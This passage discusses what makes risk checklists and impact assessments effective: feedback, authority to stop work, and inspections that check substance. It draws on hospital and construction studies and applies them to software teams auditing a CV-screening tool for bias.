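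### What successful programmes add to a prompt

The programmes with the best results gave people feedback as well as a form. In the original surgical study, each hospital had a local leader and a full-time data collector, and before it introduced the checklist, the researchers told it where its care was falling short. The construction crews got a score for their meetings or an immediate list of the hazards they had missed. Developers who fill in an impact assessment rarely get this kind of feedback, so they usually have no way to learn, for example, that they tend to overlook misuse.

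The CV-screening company could create some feedback by giving recruiters 50 randomly chosen CVs each month that the tool had ranked near the bottom, without showing the scores, and counting how many of those applicants the recruiters would have interviewed. If the number was high for people with career gaps, the team would know it had underestimated the problem. This would replace some of the guessing, but it wouldn't catch everything, because recruiters may share the tool's biases.

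Successful programmes also give somebody the authority to stop work. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, trying to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. Doctors followed a short list of precautions, and if they skipped one, a nurse could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Staff regularly saw their own unit's infection rate. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 about 18 months later.

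The authority to stop a doctor may have mattered a lot, because a junior colleague who notices a missed step would otherwise have to risk the doctor's goodwill to protect the patient. The junior researcher who kept quiet about the face-swapping algorithm had a similar problem. But the study can't show how much each part of the programme contributed. When English hospitals copied the programme, infections fell about as fast in units that hadn't started it yet as in those that had, so some of the improvement in Michigan might have happened without it.

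In a software company, the equivalent would be to let any engineer hold up a release until a named person has answered their concern in writing. Stanford's review has a comparable power because it can hold back a grant. Engineers with this power will sometimes delay a good product over an unlikely harm. A company could limit these delays by setting a deadline for the answer and letting the release go ahead if the named person accepts the risk and signs for it.

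The third addition is follow-up. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* covers 860 observed operations at five Chinese hospitals, where staff completed about 80% of the checklist overall. They completed nearly all of it at one hospital, where an inspection team went around the theatres and could impose penalties. One hospital is weak evidence, but New York's cyber defence staff also acted on their plans after putting the urgent ones on the meeting-room wall, where everyone could see what remained to be done.

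The effect of inspections also depends on what inspectors check. Ontario's government followed up by publishing how many checklists each hospital said it had completed, and hospitals soon reported almost perfect figures. The Chinese inspectors, by contrast, went into the operating theatre. If a software company only counts completed risk forms, its staff will probably complete the forms whether or not they deal with the risks. To find out whether anyone has dealt with the career-gap problem, a manager would have to ask for the test results and look at how the tool now ranks applicants with career gaps.
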